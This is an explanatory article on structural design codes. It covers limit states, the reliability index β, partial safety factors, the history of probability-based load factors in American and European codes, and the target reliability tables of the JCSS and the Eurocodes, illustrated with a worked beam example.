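# Target reliability indices and partial safety factors in structural design codes, and what they show about failure-probability targets for AI

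## What do limit state, reliability index and partial safety factor mean?

Structural design codes are the rules engineers follow when they size the beams, columns and foundations of buildings and bridges. Europe's main set is the Eurocodes, ten standards from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. Modern codes are based on a target probability of structural failure, but few of the engineers who use them ever calculate a probability. Instead, they multiply the loads by fixed numbers, divide the material strengths by other fixed numbers, and check that the reduced strength still covers the increased load. These fixed numbers are called partial safety factors, or partial factors. Code committees choose them so that structures that pass the check have a failure probability close to the target.

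Once we define "failure", a single beam is enough to show how a fixed multiplier can stand in for a probability.

### Limit states

Engineers define failure as passing a limit state. CEN's *EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2002), the Eurocode that sets out the basis of design for the other nine, defines limit states as "states beyond which the structure no longer fulfils the relevant design criteria". An ultimate limit state concerns the safety of people or of the structure, as when a beam snaps, a column buckles, a retaining wall tips over or a weld cracks after years of repeated loading. A serviceability limit state concerns ordinary use, comfort and appearance, as when a floor sags visibly or shakes underfoot.

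One beam has several limit states, since it can bend too far, shear near its supports or crack in a way that lets water in, and the engineer checks each one that matters. For simplicity, CEN allows engineers to treat a state just before collapse as the ultimate limit state. A failure probability is therefore the probability of crossing a limit that people have defined, which the structure usually reaches slightly before it physically fails.

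### One beam, worked through

Take a beam that carries a floor, and consider only bending. The loads on the floor produce a bending moment in the beam, which is the load effect S. The beam can take a certain bending moment before it gives way, which is its resistance R. Nobody knows either number exactly in advance. Steel and timber vary from piece to piece, and nobody can say how heavily future occupants will load the floor. The beam fails if

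R − S < 0.

Suppose that R has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, and that S has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 15, all in kilonewton-metres. Suppose too that both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that neither influences the other. The difference M = R − S, which engineers call the safety margin, then also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is 200 − 120 = 80. Its standard deviation comes from adding the squares of the separate ones:

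√(20² + 15²) = √625 = 25.

Failure means that the margin drops from its mean of 80 to below zero. Measured in standard deviations, that is a drop of

β = 80 / 25 = 3.2.

This number is the reliability index. The standard normal distribution function Φ converts it into a probability: Φ(−3.2) = 0.00069, or about 7 in 10,000. Köhler (2021), in *Aspects of Structural Safety*, a set of course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the general form for two independent normal variables, with μ for a mean and σ for a standard deviation:

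β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²), and failure probability = Φ(−β).

Real problems seldom involve just two normal variables, so the official definition derives β from the failure probability. ISO's *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015), the international standard better known as ISO 2394, describes β as a "substitute for the failure probability" and defines it as −Φ⁻¹ of that probability. Any failure probability therefore has a β, however that probability was calculated. β adds no information, but it is more convenient because it turns numbers such as 0.000032 into numbers such as 4.0 and goes straight into the formula for design values.

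The scale is far from linear, and a reader who treats β like an ordinary score will misjudge it.

| β | Failure probability | About one in | Times smaller than the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.023 | 44 | – |
| 2.5 | 0.0062 | 160 | 3.7 |
| 3.0 | 0.00135 | 740 | 4.6 |
| 3.5 | 0.00023 | 4,300 | 5.8 |
| 4.0 | 0.000032 | 32,000 | 7.3 |
| 4.5 | 0.0000034 | 290,000 | 9.3 |
| 5.0 | 0.00000029 | 3,500,000 | 11.9 |

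Raising β by 0.5 cuts the failure probability roughly fourfold at the top of the table and twelvefold at the bottom. Raising it from 4.0 to 4.1 cuts the probability by about a third. As a rule of thumb, Köhler's *Target Reliability II* pairs a β of 3.1 with a probability of one in a thousand, 3.7 with one in ten thousand, 4.2 with one in a hundred thousand and 4.7 with one in a million.

Because of the same steepness, a small increase in strength greatly reduces the calculated failure probability. If the designer raises the mean resistance of the example beam from 200 to 207.5, an increase of less than 4%, and the scatter stays the same, β rises from 3.2 to 3.5 and the failure probability drops to about a third of its former value. A modest error in the assumed strength likewise changes the calculated probability by a large factor.

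A β also means little without its reference period, the time over which the failure probability is calculated. If S is the largest load effect in one year, then 7 in 10,000 is the probability of failure per year. If each year were an independent trial, the same beam would have about a 3.4% chance of failing at least once in 50 years, which corresponds to a β of 1.8. The 3.4% is on the high side because the years are not independent, since a weak beam stays weak.

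### Sensitivity factors and the most probable failure point

The calculation so far treats strength and load together, but a code has to treat them separately because one committee writes the rules for steel, another writes the rules for snow, and neither knows which roof the steel will support. The distance between the mean strength and the mean load therefore has to be divided into a part for strength and a part for load.

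In the example, that distance is 80, or 3.2 × 25. Since 625 = 400 + 225, dividing by 25 splits the 25 into 16 + 9. The strength's share of the distance is then 3.2 × 16 = 51.2, and the load's share is 3.2 × 9 = 28.8. Subtracting 51.2 from the mean resistance gives 148.8, as does adding 28.8 to the mean load effect.

Engineers write the split with sensitivity factors, for which the symbol is α. Each is the variable's own standard deviation divided by that of the margin:

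α_R = 20 / 25 = 0.8 and α_S = −15 / 25 = −0.6.

The minus sign records that a high load causes failure, whereas for resistance it is a low value that does so. The squares of the factors add up to one (0.64 + 0.36), so uncertainty about the strength accounts for 64% of the variance of the margin. With α in hand, a single formula serves for both variables:

mean − α × β × standard deviation,

which gives 200 − 0.8 × 3.2 × 20 = 148.8 for the resistance and 120 + 0.6 × 3.2 × 15 = 148.8 for the load effect.

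The beam can reach its limit through infinitely many combinations of load and resistance, from an average load on a very weak beam to an extreme load on an average beam. The most probable is a moderately weak beam under a moderately heavy load, with both variables equal to 148.8. Engineers call this the design point. The resistance there is 2.56 standard deviations below its mean, and about one beam in 190 is that weak or weaker. The load effect is 1.92 standard deviations above its mean, a level it reaches or exceeds about one time in 36. An average load effect of 120 meeting a resistance of 120 is about 18 times less likely than the design point, and an average resistance of 200 meeting a load effect of 200 is about 9,000 times less likely. Köhler shows this geometrically. When both variables are plotted in standard deviations from their means, the limit state is a straight line, and the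 design point is the point on that line nearest the origin. Its distance from the origin is β, which here is √(2.56² + 1.92²) = 3.2.

The separation is incomplete, as Köhler acknowledges. Each α contains the standard deviations of both variables, so the strength side of the sum still depends on the load. In one worked example from the notes, the load on a metal rod in tension varies far more, relative to its mean, than the rod's strength does (34% against 10%). For a required β of 3.8, the rod needs a cross-section of about 2.6 square millimetres, and the sensitivity factors are roughly 0.6 for strength and −0.8 for load, nearly the reverse of the beam's. Strictly, then, every structure has its own pair of factors, and finding them means solving the full probability problem that the code was meant to spare the engineer. The Eurocodes avoid this by using fixed standard values of 0.8 for strength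 and −0.7 for load.

The beam example also used the normal distribution for convenience. Engineers often describe the largest load in a year with the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail. If the beam's load effect follows a Gumbel distribution with the same mean of 120 and standard deviation of 15, the failure probability rises from 7 to about 25 in 10,000, and β falls to 2.8. With such distributions, or with a limit state that is not a straight line, engineers need numerical methods to find the failure point.

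### Characteristic values, design values and partial factors

Engineers in ordinary design offices start from characteristic values, which the codes and product standards supply, because they don't have a mean and standard deviation for the steel that a contractor will buy next year. For strengths, CEN sets the characteristic value at the 5% fractile, so one specimen in twenty would fall below it. For snow, wind and temperature, the characteristic value is the level with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year, or once in 50 years on average. For a load that hardly varies, such as the weight of the structure itself, it can be the mean. Where there are too few data to set a value in these ways, CEN accepts a nominal value based on experience or physical limits.

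A characteristic value is already cautious for most strengths and weather loads, though nowhere near cautious enough alone. The partial factor supplies the rest. The engineer multiplies the characteristic load by one factor and divides the characteristic strength by another, and the results are the design values. In the notation of Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, where E stands for the load effect and the subscript k for a characteristic value, the structure passes if

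R_k / γ_M ≥ γ_E × E_k.

The beam's partial safety factors can be derived from its β of 3.2. Its characteristic resistance is 200 − 1.645 × 20 = 167.1, because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. Let the characteristic load effect be the mean, 120. Both design values should equal 148.8, the value at the most probable failure point, so the factor on strength must be 167.1 / 148.8 = 1.12 and the factor on load must be 148.8 / 120 = 1.24. An engineer can now check the beam in one line using only 167.1, 120, 1.12 and 1.24, because the choice of factors already accounts for β.

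The size of a partial factor alone is a poor measure of safety, because it depends on how the code defines the characteristic value. If the code had defined the characteristic load effect as the value with a 2% chance of being exceeded, it would have been 150.8 instead of 120, and the load factor would have been 0.99, but the beam and its failure probability would have been the same. Comparing the factors of two codes therefore requires comparing their characteristic values too.

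CEN builds the partial factors from components that cover different sources of uncertainty. For loads, one component covers the possibility that the load is worse than assumed, and another covers errors in the model that converts loads into effects such as bending moments. For strength, there are similar components for the material and the resistance model. Engineers normally see only the combined factors. When two variable loads act together, such as wind and snow, a further coefficient reduces the less important one, because both are unlikely to peak at the same time.

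According to *Eurocodes reliability basics*, an article from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, the "safety" coefficients in older, fully deterministic codes covered every uncertainty at once. For the example beam, such an overall safety factor would be the ratio of the mean resistance to the mean load effect, 200 / 120 = 1.67. This ratio doesn't account for scatter. A second beam with the same means but larger standard deviations, 32 for the resistance and 24 for the load effect, would also have a factor of 1.67. However, its margin would have a standard deviation of 40, so β would be 2.0 and the failure probability about 1 in 44, some 33 times that of the first beam.

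Partial factors can account for differences in variability, up to a point, because a code can put a larger factor on a material or load that varies more. They can also account for loads that help keep a structure stable. For example, the weight of a floor slab inside a building may stop the balcony at its outer end from tipping. Multiplying that weight by a factor above one would overstate the design's safety, so CEN requires different factors for permanent loads depending on whether they are harmful or helpful.

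### The levels of design method

The partial factor method is the simplest of several ways to design a structure for reliability. ISO distinguishes three approaches: semi-probabilistic (the partial factor method), reliability-based and risk-informed. Engineers often split the reliability-based approach in two, according to how fully it describes the uncertainties, and number the resulting four levels.

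At Level 1 the engineer applies the factors in the code and compares design values. The calculation contains no probabilities. Each check covers one member and one kind of failure, so it leaves out how members interact when one gives way. This is a limitation because the reliability of a part can differ a good deal from that of the whole structure. *Reliability*, a chapter of the model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international expert body, contrasts redundant structures, in which other members can take over from a failed one, with those in which a local failure quickly brings down the rest.

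Levels 2 and 3 replace the fixed factors with a calculated β, which the engineer compares with a target. Level 2 typically describes each variable by its mean and standard deviation, much as in the beam example, whereas Level 3 uses full probability distributions. If the target were 3.5, the engineer would have to strengthen the example beam, whose β is 3.2. What a collapse would cost and how many people it would kill are considered earlier, when somebody chooses the target, and are not part of the calculation.

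Level 4 has no preset target. The engineer, or more likely a team, estimates each design option's cost, its probability of failure and the harm a failure would do, then looks for the option with the best expected outcome. The options can include inspection, monitoring or stricter quality control, which may reduce risk more cheaply than extra steel. Köhler describes this approach as very flexible but says it demands a lot of expertise. Köhler also assumes that the analysis will inform the decision-maker rather than dictate the decision.

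Engineers ordinarily use Level 1, the semi-probabilistic calculation that Vrouwenvelder (2014) calls the simplification used in daily practice. The revised edition of EN 1990 keeps this approach, with the partial factor method as the primary basis for verification (UNI, the Italian standards body, *Scope of FprEN 1990*). CEN permits direct probabilistic design as an alternative, and the relevant authority can set conditions for it. Köhler explains that, in practice, engineers use reliability-based design for structures with unusual uncertainties, and risk-informed design when the consequences are exceptional as well.

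Code committees also use the higher levels, and this use matters more for ordinary buildings. Committees work at Levels 2 and 3 when they choose partial factors, and Level 4 is the method for deriving the targets. A committee does the probability calculation once for a whole class of structures, and thousands of engineers then apply the result. This works only when the class is familiar. ISO's *Bases for design of structures*, the companion standard for semi-probabilistic design, covers only structures for which enough knowledge and experience of design and construction is commonly available.

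## How did failure probabilities enter structural codes?

Engineers were keeping buildings safe long before anyone could calculate how likely one was to fail. Until the 1960s, they mostly estimated the loads a structure would carry in ordinary use, calculated the stress in each member, and checked that it stayed below an allowable stress, which was a fixed fraction of the material's strength.

The National Bureau of Standards' *NBS Special Publication 577* (1980), the study behind the first probability-based load factors in American codes, lists some of these fractions. Many steel beams could work at 66% of the stress at which steel yields, whereas timber could work at only 20–25% of the strength that small, knot-free specimens reached in short tests. The fractions reflected the profession's feeling about how much each material varied. Bruce Ellingwood, who led the study, later wrote in NIST's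 *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* that a safety factor of 5/3 "simply represented a value judgment" by the people who wrote the standard. They based it on experience, and nobody knew what risk of failure it implied. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Bureau's present name.)

Experience was a good guide as long as construction changed slowly, but limiting stress to a single fraction of a material's strength gave uneven safety. Suppose an engineer designs two concrete roofs for the same snow load, one with heavy beams and slabs and the other a thin folded plate. Both pass the same check, but the heavy roof is less likely to fail because more of its stress comes from its own weight, which engineers can predict much better than snow.

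Allowable stresses could also be dangerous when one load counteracted another. In an example from the Bureau, the weight of a structure puts its base under 400 pounds per square inch (psi) of compression, while the wind puts one side of the base under 500 psi of tension. The net tension is 100 psi, half of the material's tensile strength of 200 psi, so the design seems to have a safety factor of two. But a wind load only 20% higher raises the tension from the wind to 600 psi and the net tension to 200 psi. The Bureau cites the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England, which engineers attributed to this cause.

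### Partial factors without a target

Separate factors for each load and for strength dealt with both problems. By the 1970s the American concrete code required, for beams under gravity loads,

0.9 R ≥ 1.4 D + 1.7 L,

where R is the nominal strength, D is the effect of the dead load (the structure's own weight) and L is the effect of the live load (people, furniture and stored goods). American codes multiply strength by a resistance factor below one instead of dividing it by a factor above one.

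Nobody had derived the factors 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 from a target probability of failure. According to the National Bureau of Standards, code writers chose such factors largely by subjective judgment. They used statistics only to set the nominal loads and strengths.

A committee of the Institution of Structural Engineers called for more rational design methods in its *Report on Structural Safety* (1955), but left the numerical values to the committees that wrote the codes. Twenty years later, Britain's concrete code had partial factors and defined the purpose of design as achieving "acceptable probabilities" that a structure would not become unfit for use. *Correspondence (1) on Reinforced Concrete Beams* (1975), published in the Institution's journal, pointed out that the code never specified the acceptable probability, although the whole concept depended on it.

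### Freudenthal, Cornell and the JCSS

The theory for calculating such a probability already existed. Columbia University's *Father of Structural Reliability* gives that title to Alfred Freudenthal, who joined the university in 1949. Freudenthal (1961) proposed the risk of failure as the basis for analysing safety, and described both loads and strengths with probability distributions. Engineers could now define safety in terms of the probability of failure and, in principle, calculate that probability by adding up the probabilities of every combination in which the load exceeds the strength. Freudenthal also treated redundant structures separately from those without spare members, and tied the analysis to a finite working life.

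Engineers seldom had the data they needed. Failures happen in the tails of the distributions, where a structure is unusually weak or a load unusually heavy, and few test programmes are large enough to describe the tails. The choice of distribution strongly affects the tails, as the beam example showed.

In *A Probability-Based Structural Code*, Cornell (1969) avoided this problem with a framework that needed only means and standard deviations (or their ratio), which engineers could estimate with some confidence. The framework covered both measurable uncertainty and what Cornell called the "professional" kind, and its simple format looked familiar to designers. It gave code committees a workable measure of reliability that they could apply to hundreds of designs. Later researchers refined the calculation, chiefly by centring it on the most probable failure point instead of on the mean values.

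The committees for different materials also had to agree with each other. Most buildings mix steel, concrete and other materials, so designers would struggle if each material's code had its own loads and idea of safety. In Europe, the concrete specialists of the Comité Européen du Béton (CEB) took the lead. According to the CEB's successor, the International Federation for Structural Concrete (fib), they prompted the creation of a Liaison Committee in 1961 to coordinate the international civil engineering associations. In 1971 the Liaison Committee created the JCSS, with Julio Ferry-Borges of Portugal as its first chair. The basic idea, Vrouwenvelder writes in *The Joint Committee on Structural Safety*, was that the principles of safety should be the same for all materials and all types of structural element.

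By 1975 the JCSS had adopted CEB's goal of a unified system of codes, according to the minutes in CIB's *Meeting of Working Commission W18* (1975), from a group of timber specialists at the International Council for Building Research. Volume I would set out safety rules common to all materials. Separate volumes would cover concrete, steel and composite structures, with others to follow, and the JCSS had asked the timber group to draft the one on timber. Each draft would go to ISO for approval. The Eurocodes later took much the same form, with EN 1990 as the general volume.

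### Reading targets from existing buildings

Cornell's method gave a β for any design, but it didn't give committees a way to decide how high β should be. Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, dates the search for a target to 1970–1985. Codes had no formal targets before 1970 and began to include them after 1985.

In Britain, the Construction Industry Research and Information Association (CIRIA) published Report 63, on rationalising the safety factors in structural codes, in 1977. Vrouwenvelder lists the report's target β as above 4. *Code Servicing Panel on Rationalisation of y-Factors* (1979) found that much research was still needed before partial factors would have a consistent and logical basis.

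In 1978, the Nordic Committee on Building Regulations (NKB) set one-year targets that depended on how serious a failure would be and how the structure would fail. A ductile member deforms a good deal before it breaks and may have spare capacity, whereas a brittle one can break without warning.

| Consequences of failure | Ductile, with extra capacity | Ductile, no extra capacity | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|
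| Less serious | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Serious | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Very serious | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

From the top left corner to the bottom right, the permitted failure probability falls about 10,000-fold.

The American study has the fullest published record. Several disasters, including the 1971 San Fernando earthquake and the 1978 collapse of the Hartford Civic Arena roof under snow and ice, had exposed weaknesses in the codes. The National Bureau of Standards ran the secretariat of the committee for A58, the national standard on design loads. In summer 1979, Ellingwood brought Cornell, Theodore Galambos and James MacGregor to the Bureau to work out a set of load factors for all common building materials.

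The team began with designs that just met the codes of the day, for beams, columns, walls and other members in steel, concrete, masonry, timber and aluminium. It calculated β for each, using the same method and the best available statistics. Then it examined how β changed with the material, the kind of load and the ratio between loads, and chose target values that represented existing practice. Finally, it looked for load factors that would reproduce those targets.

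The reliability indices (β) of existing designs varied widely, from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to more than 7 for certain masonry walls. A typical brick wall had a β of 7.4 with inspected workmanship and 4.7 without inspection. Laminated timber beams had values of about 2.1 to 2.6. The largest systematic differences were between kinds of load.

| Loads | β of existing designs | Target β | Failure probability at the target | Recommended factored load |
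|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead and live, or dead and snow | 2.5–3.0 for many beams and columns | 3.0 | 1 in 740 | 1.2 D + 1.6 L, or 1.2 D + 1.6 S |
| Dead, live and wind | Close to 2 where wind dominates | 2.5 | 1 in 160 | 1.2 D + 0.5 L + 1.3 W |
| Dead, live and earthquake | About 2.0 in Boston and 1.5 in Los Angeles for steel beams | 1.75 | 1 in 25 | 1.2 D + 0.5 L + 1.5 E |

S, W and E stand for snow, wind and earthquake loads, and the probabilities refer to a period of 50 years. The team called these probabilities notional and pointed to effects that the calculation left out, such as the cladding and neighbouring members that help a weak member to carry the load. Taken literally, the last row would mean that a member designed to the target had a 4% chance of reaching its limit in an earthquake during those 50 years. Part of the difference for wind came from the codes, all of which allowed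 a third more stress when wind was acting (or an equivalent reduction in the loads).

The National Bureau of Standards team kept the targets for wind and earthquake loads lower than those for gravity loads because buildings did not seem to be having problems. The team acknowledged that the difference was still an open question and offered the profession four ways to resolve it. Engineers could show that the usual wind and earthquake calculations were conservative, show that gravity designs were safer than necessary, explain why lower safety was appropriate for wind and earthquakes, or agree to raise safety for those loads. The team saw arguments for and against all four and left the debate to the profession.

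The load factors came from an optimisation. For each likely ratio of live to dead load, the team calculated the strength that would meet the target exactly and the strength that a trial set of factors would require. The best factors were those that minimised

Σ pᵢ (R_target,i − R_factors,i)²,

where pᵢ is the weight given to the i-th ratio. For steel, the largest weight went to a live load twice the dead load, and for concrete to a live load half the dead load. These weights were the team's best estimates and did not rest on extensive data.

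Judgement also shaped the load factors. The best factor for dead load was about 1.10, but the team set it at 1.2 because it was "doubtful that the profession would accept" a value that low. The best live-load factor was 2.10 for steel beams and 1.83 or 1.61 for concrete beams, depending on the reinforcement. The team chose 1.6 for every material and left each material's committee to choose a resistance factor to match.

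The new rules were meant to produce much the same buildings as the old ones, and for a common type of concrete beam they require nearly the same strength. If the live load equals the dead load, the old code required a nominal strength of (1.4 + 1.7) / 0.9 = 3.44 times the dead load. The new load factors, with the resistance factor of 0.81 that the team calculated for this type of beam, require (1.2 + 1.6) / 0.81 = 3.46 times. If the live load is three times the dead load, the new rules require about 3% more strength than the old, and if it is half the dead load, about 1% less. The 3.0 target therefore describes the safety that engineers were already providing, as calculated by one method.

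If a committee takes its target from existing practice, and the assumed distributions are somewhat wrong, the error largely cancels out because it affects the β of old and new designs alike. It would not cancel if the target came from another source, such as accident statistics. The weakness of using existing practice is that a good record shows that designs are strong enough, but not whether they are much stronger than they need to be.

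Targets differed between countries, and Vrouwenvelder's list of values published around 1985 has 3.0 for the United States, 3.3 for Belgium, 3.6 for the Netherlands, 4.2 for the Nordic countries and 4.7 for Germany. Much of the spread comes from differences in the reference period. In 1981, the German researchers König and Hosser gave 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for 50 years, which describe nearly the same level of safety. But the 50-year values still differ, and a β of 3.8 means a failure probability about 19 times smaller than the American 3.0 does.

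According to Vrouwenvelder, the central value in today's codes comes from calibration against earlier codes, and the differences between classes of structure come from economics, human safety and the environment. Ditlevsen's *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* concluded in 1997 that calibration to existing practice still seemed to be "the only practicable and politically reasonable solution".

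### From research to the Eurocodes

In the United States, the A58 committee quickly adopted the new load factors, including them in the 1982 edition of its standard. NIST reports that the factors remained essentially unchanged over the next two decades. The standard is now ASCE 7, published by the American Society of Civil Engineers.

Europe took longer, because many countries had to agree. The JCSS published a proposal for direct probabilistic design in 1989–90 and a background document for the draft Eurocode on the basis of design in 1996. It also checked the drafts. In *Koordination und Entwicklung eines probabilistischen Sicherheitskonzepts für neue und bestehende Tragwerke*, which covers the work of a JCSS group of about 30 members, Diamantidis (1999) reports reliability indices from 2.9 to 6.1 for concrete columns designed to the Eurocodes, some of them below the acceptable level. In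 *Steel design and reliability using Eurocode 3*, Byfield (1996) notes that the factors for steel came partly from statistical analysis and partly from experience of what had proved safe, and that the statistics on steel went back to the 1970s.

In 2001 the JCSS published its Probabilistic Model Code to support full probabilistic design, a different purpose from that of the Eurocodes. ISO already treated full probabilistic design as equivalent to the partial factor method. But Vrouwenvelder explains that engineers who wanted to use it had no standard distributions to work with, whereas the partial factor method had a complete set of codes. The Model Code filled this gap with one part on the basis of design, one on loads and one on materials. Vrouwenvelder expected the first version to have many shortcomings and asked researchers and designers for corrections.

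CEN published EN 1990 in 2002. Its target reliability indices for ordinary structures are 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for 50 years, the same pair that König and Hosser had published in 1981. The rest of the first-generation Eurocodes followed by 2007, and Britain withdrew its conflicting national standards in 2010, according to the British Standards Institution's *Background paper to the NA to BS EN 1992-1-1*.

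A second generation is now replacing the first. The European Commission's *Second generation of the Eurocodes* lists new requirements for assessing and reusing existing structures and stronger ones for robustness, along with changes to make the codes easier to use. CEN/TC 250, the CEN committee responsible for the Eurocodes, set three deadlines:

| Deadline | What has to happen by then |
|---|---|
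| 30 March 2026 | National standards bodies receive the final texts |
| 30 September 2027 | Each country publishes the new Eurocodes as national standards |
| 30 March 2028 | Each country withdraws conflicting standards, including the first generation |

Countries are publishing the second-generation Eurocodes on different schedules. Ireland's standards body will publish the whole set at the end of March 2027 (NSAI, 2026), and its national annexes are due that September. Norway will publish everything together at the start of 2028, according to Standard Norway's *Next generation Eurocodes (second-generation)*. British engineers can already obtain parts of the second generation, but BSI advises them in *Set of BS EN 1991-1-2:2002 National Annex* to treat the first as the applicable standard until 30 March 2028 unless the relevant authority specifies otherwise. The first generation therefore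 still governs ordinary design in all three countries as of December 2026.

### From committee document to law

The JCSS draws its members from professional associations, and its role is "pre-normative", meaning that it does the research and drafting that come before a standard. Its targets are recommendations that take effect only if a standards body adopts them.

In Europe, a technical committee of CEN, the European standards body, drafts the Eurocodes, and the national standards bodies vote on them. According to the European Commission's *Second generation Eurocodes*, the 31 countries of the EU and the European Free Trade Association and the United Kingdom have adopted them. In the United States, the A58 committee had a similar role. It included researchers, building-code groups, industry and trade associations, and it had to give those affected a chance to comment before it voted. The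 committee for each structural material could then decide whether to adapt its standard to the new loads.

Even after a European vote on the Eurocodes, each country sets certain values, including many partial factors, in its own national annex. These values are called nationally determined parameters. Early versions of Eurocode 3 printed them in boxes, and countries filled in their own through National Application Documents. Designers must use the annex of the country where the structure will stand, as Engineers Ireland reminds its members, so an Irish firm designing a bridge in Norway has to use Norwegian values. Two countries can therefore apply the same Eurocode with different factors and get different levels of safety.

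In the last stage, each country must bring the new version into its own legislative system, according to Engineers Ireland. In England, the Building Regulations set the legal requirements, and government guidance explains how to comply. When the government planned to revise its guidance on one requirement, Regulation A3, it commissioned its own calibration. The resulting report for the DTLR, then the department responsible for the regulations, tested whether the proposed building categories gave "a sensible level of safety" without undue cost. Some early results put buildings in inconsistent or inappropriate risk categories because people could interpret the inputs in more than one way.

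## What reliability do today's codes require, and of which structures?

A target reliability index is useful only if engineers agree on how to calculate β. If the target is 3.0, the example beam would pass if engineers assumed a normal distribution for its load (β = 3.2) and fail if they assumed a Gumbel distribution (β = 2.8). *Modification of partial safety factors for a semi-probabilistic evaluation* (Loebjinski, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats β as a value for comparison that should always be read together with the assumptions behind it.

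### The JCSS Probabilistic Model Code

The JCSS's Probabilistic Model Code supplies those assumptions. Its part on the basis of design explains how to calculate reliability and what level to aim for, and the parts on loads and materials give the probability distributions. A typical entry gives a type of distribution and a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For timber, Loebjinski and colleagues took lognormal distributions from the JCSS models, with coefficients of 25% for bending strength, 20% for compression and 30% for tension.

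Experts still revise these numbers. Loebjinski and colleagues note that a draft report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) used 20% for the bending strength of timber, and assumed more scatter in snow and wind than they did. The finished report, JRC's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), has an annex of probability models that reflects the Eurocode committees' current knowledge.

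Some engineers would rather keep non-probabilistic codes because they think the data are too scarce for probabilistic ones. The JCSS agrees that data are often scarce but replies that this is equally true for both approaches. A committee that picks a safety factor without good data also makes a judgement about uncertainty, but less openly.

The JCSS Model Code also limits the error from approximate calculation methods, which should not overstate β by more than 5% of the target. At a target of 4.2, this allows a true β of 3.99 and a failure probability about 2.5 times the intended one.

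The JCSS's *Target Reliability* sets one-year reliability targets for ultimate limit states, based on the consequences of failure and the cost of making the structure safer. The JCSS calls the values tentative and rounds the probabilities.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
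| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

The middle value, 4.2, is for the most common design situation. The JCSS derived the table by weighing costs against benefits, so the target falls as safety gets more expensive. The cost of safety affects the target more than the consequences of failure do. Going from large to small cost cuts the permitted failure probability 100-fold in every column, whereas going from minor to large consequences cuts it only 10- or 20-fold.

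To classify the consequences, the engineer calculates a cost ratio:

ρ = (construction cost + direct cost of failure) / construction cost.

If an apartment building costs €20 million to build and its collapse would cost another €50 million, ρ is 70 / 20 = 3.5.

| Consequences | ρ | Cost of failure, as a multiple of construction cost | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Below about 2 | Below 1 | Farm buildings, silos, masts |
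| Moderate | 2 to 5 | 1 to 4 | Offices, factories, apartment buildings |
| Large | 5 to 10 | 4 to 9 | Main bridges, theatres, hospitals, high-rise buildings |

The ratio is less exact than it looks because, as Holický (2017) points out in *Reliability Required for Heritage Structures*, the JCSS does not make clear what counts as a direct cost of failure. If a bridge collapses, the total depends heavily on whether the engineer includes the cost of years of detours. Holický's analysis includes both direct and indirect costs.

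The cost of safety depends largely on how much the loads and strengths vary. The normal row applies to coefficients of variation between 10% and 30%. Above 40%, as in many earthquake and accident situations, the JCSS recommends a lower target because high reliability would be prohibitively expensive. Below 10%, a little extra material greatly increases β, so the JCSS recommends a higher target.

Engineers may also have to adjust the target for the structure's behaviour and lifetime. The JCSS recommends more reliability for members that break without warning and for structures with several equally important ways to fail. It allows less for structures that will stand for under about ten years. For permanent damage that only affects use or appearance, the one-year target indices are far lower, from 1.3 to 2.3, which means a yearly chance of such damage of roughly 1 in 10 to 1 in 100.

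### When no standard target applies

The table stops at a ρ of 10. If ρ is higher and the cost of failure is also large in absolute terms, the JCSS regards the consequences as extreme and recommends a full cost-benefit analysis instead of a standard target. It adds that the conclusion might be not to build the structure.

The condition about absolute cost excludes trivial cases. A €2,000 shop sign that could fall and wreck a €30,000 car has a ρ of 16, but an engineer can choose its brackets without a full analysis. A €100 million dam that could do €5 billion of damage to the town below has a ρ of 51 and requires a full analysis.

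The targets in the table apply once somebody has decided to build, and they set how strong the structure should be. For a structure whose failure would have extreme consequences, the rule requires the analysis to cover whether any affordable level of strength would make the project worthwhile. The JCSS does not forbid such structures or set a maximum ρ.

### The Eurocode targets

The targets in the first-generation EN 1990 depend only on the consequences of failure. Holický lists them with examples:

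| Class | Examples | β for 1 year | β for 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 (low consequences) | Farm buildings | 4.2 (1 in 75,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,100) |
| CC2 (medium) | Homes and offices | 4.7 (1 in 770,000) | 3.8 (1 in 14,000) |
| CC3 (high) | Bridges, public buildings | 5.2 (1 in 10 million) | 4.3 (1 in 117,000) |

The Eurocode's targets are stricter than the JCSS's. For an ordinary office building, its target one-year failure probability is about a tenth of the JCSS's, and its target β of 4.7 equals the highest in the JCSS table. ISO's 1998 standard had a wider range of targets, with β from 0 to 4.3 for the whole life of the structure. A β of 0 means a 50% chance of failure, which ISO considered acceptable where the consequences were small and safety was expensive.

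Engineers who use partial factors account for the class by multiplying the loads by a factor, K_FI. EN 1990:2002 recommends 0.9 for the lowest class, 1.0 for the middle one and 1.1 for the highest. The partial factor on a variable load such as snow is normally 1.5, so it becomes 1.65 for a concert hall and 1.35 for a barn.

The second generation of the Eurocode keeps 3.8 as its central reference value, according to *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’*, a presentation by the chair of the CEN subcommittee responsible for the standard (Formichi, 2025). National authorities can still choose their own targets, and a revised annex gives them more guidance on how to do so. They should consider the consequences of failure, whether it would come with warning, public aversion to it, and the cost of reducing the risk. Cost can therefore influence a national target, although the Eurocode's three classes do not depend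 on it.

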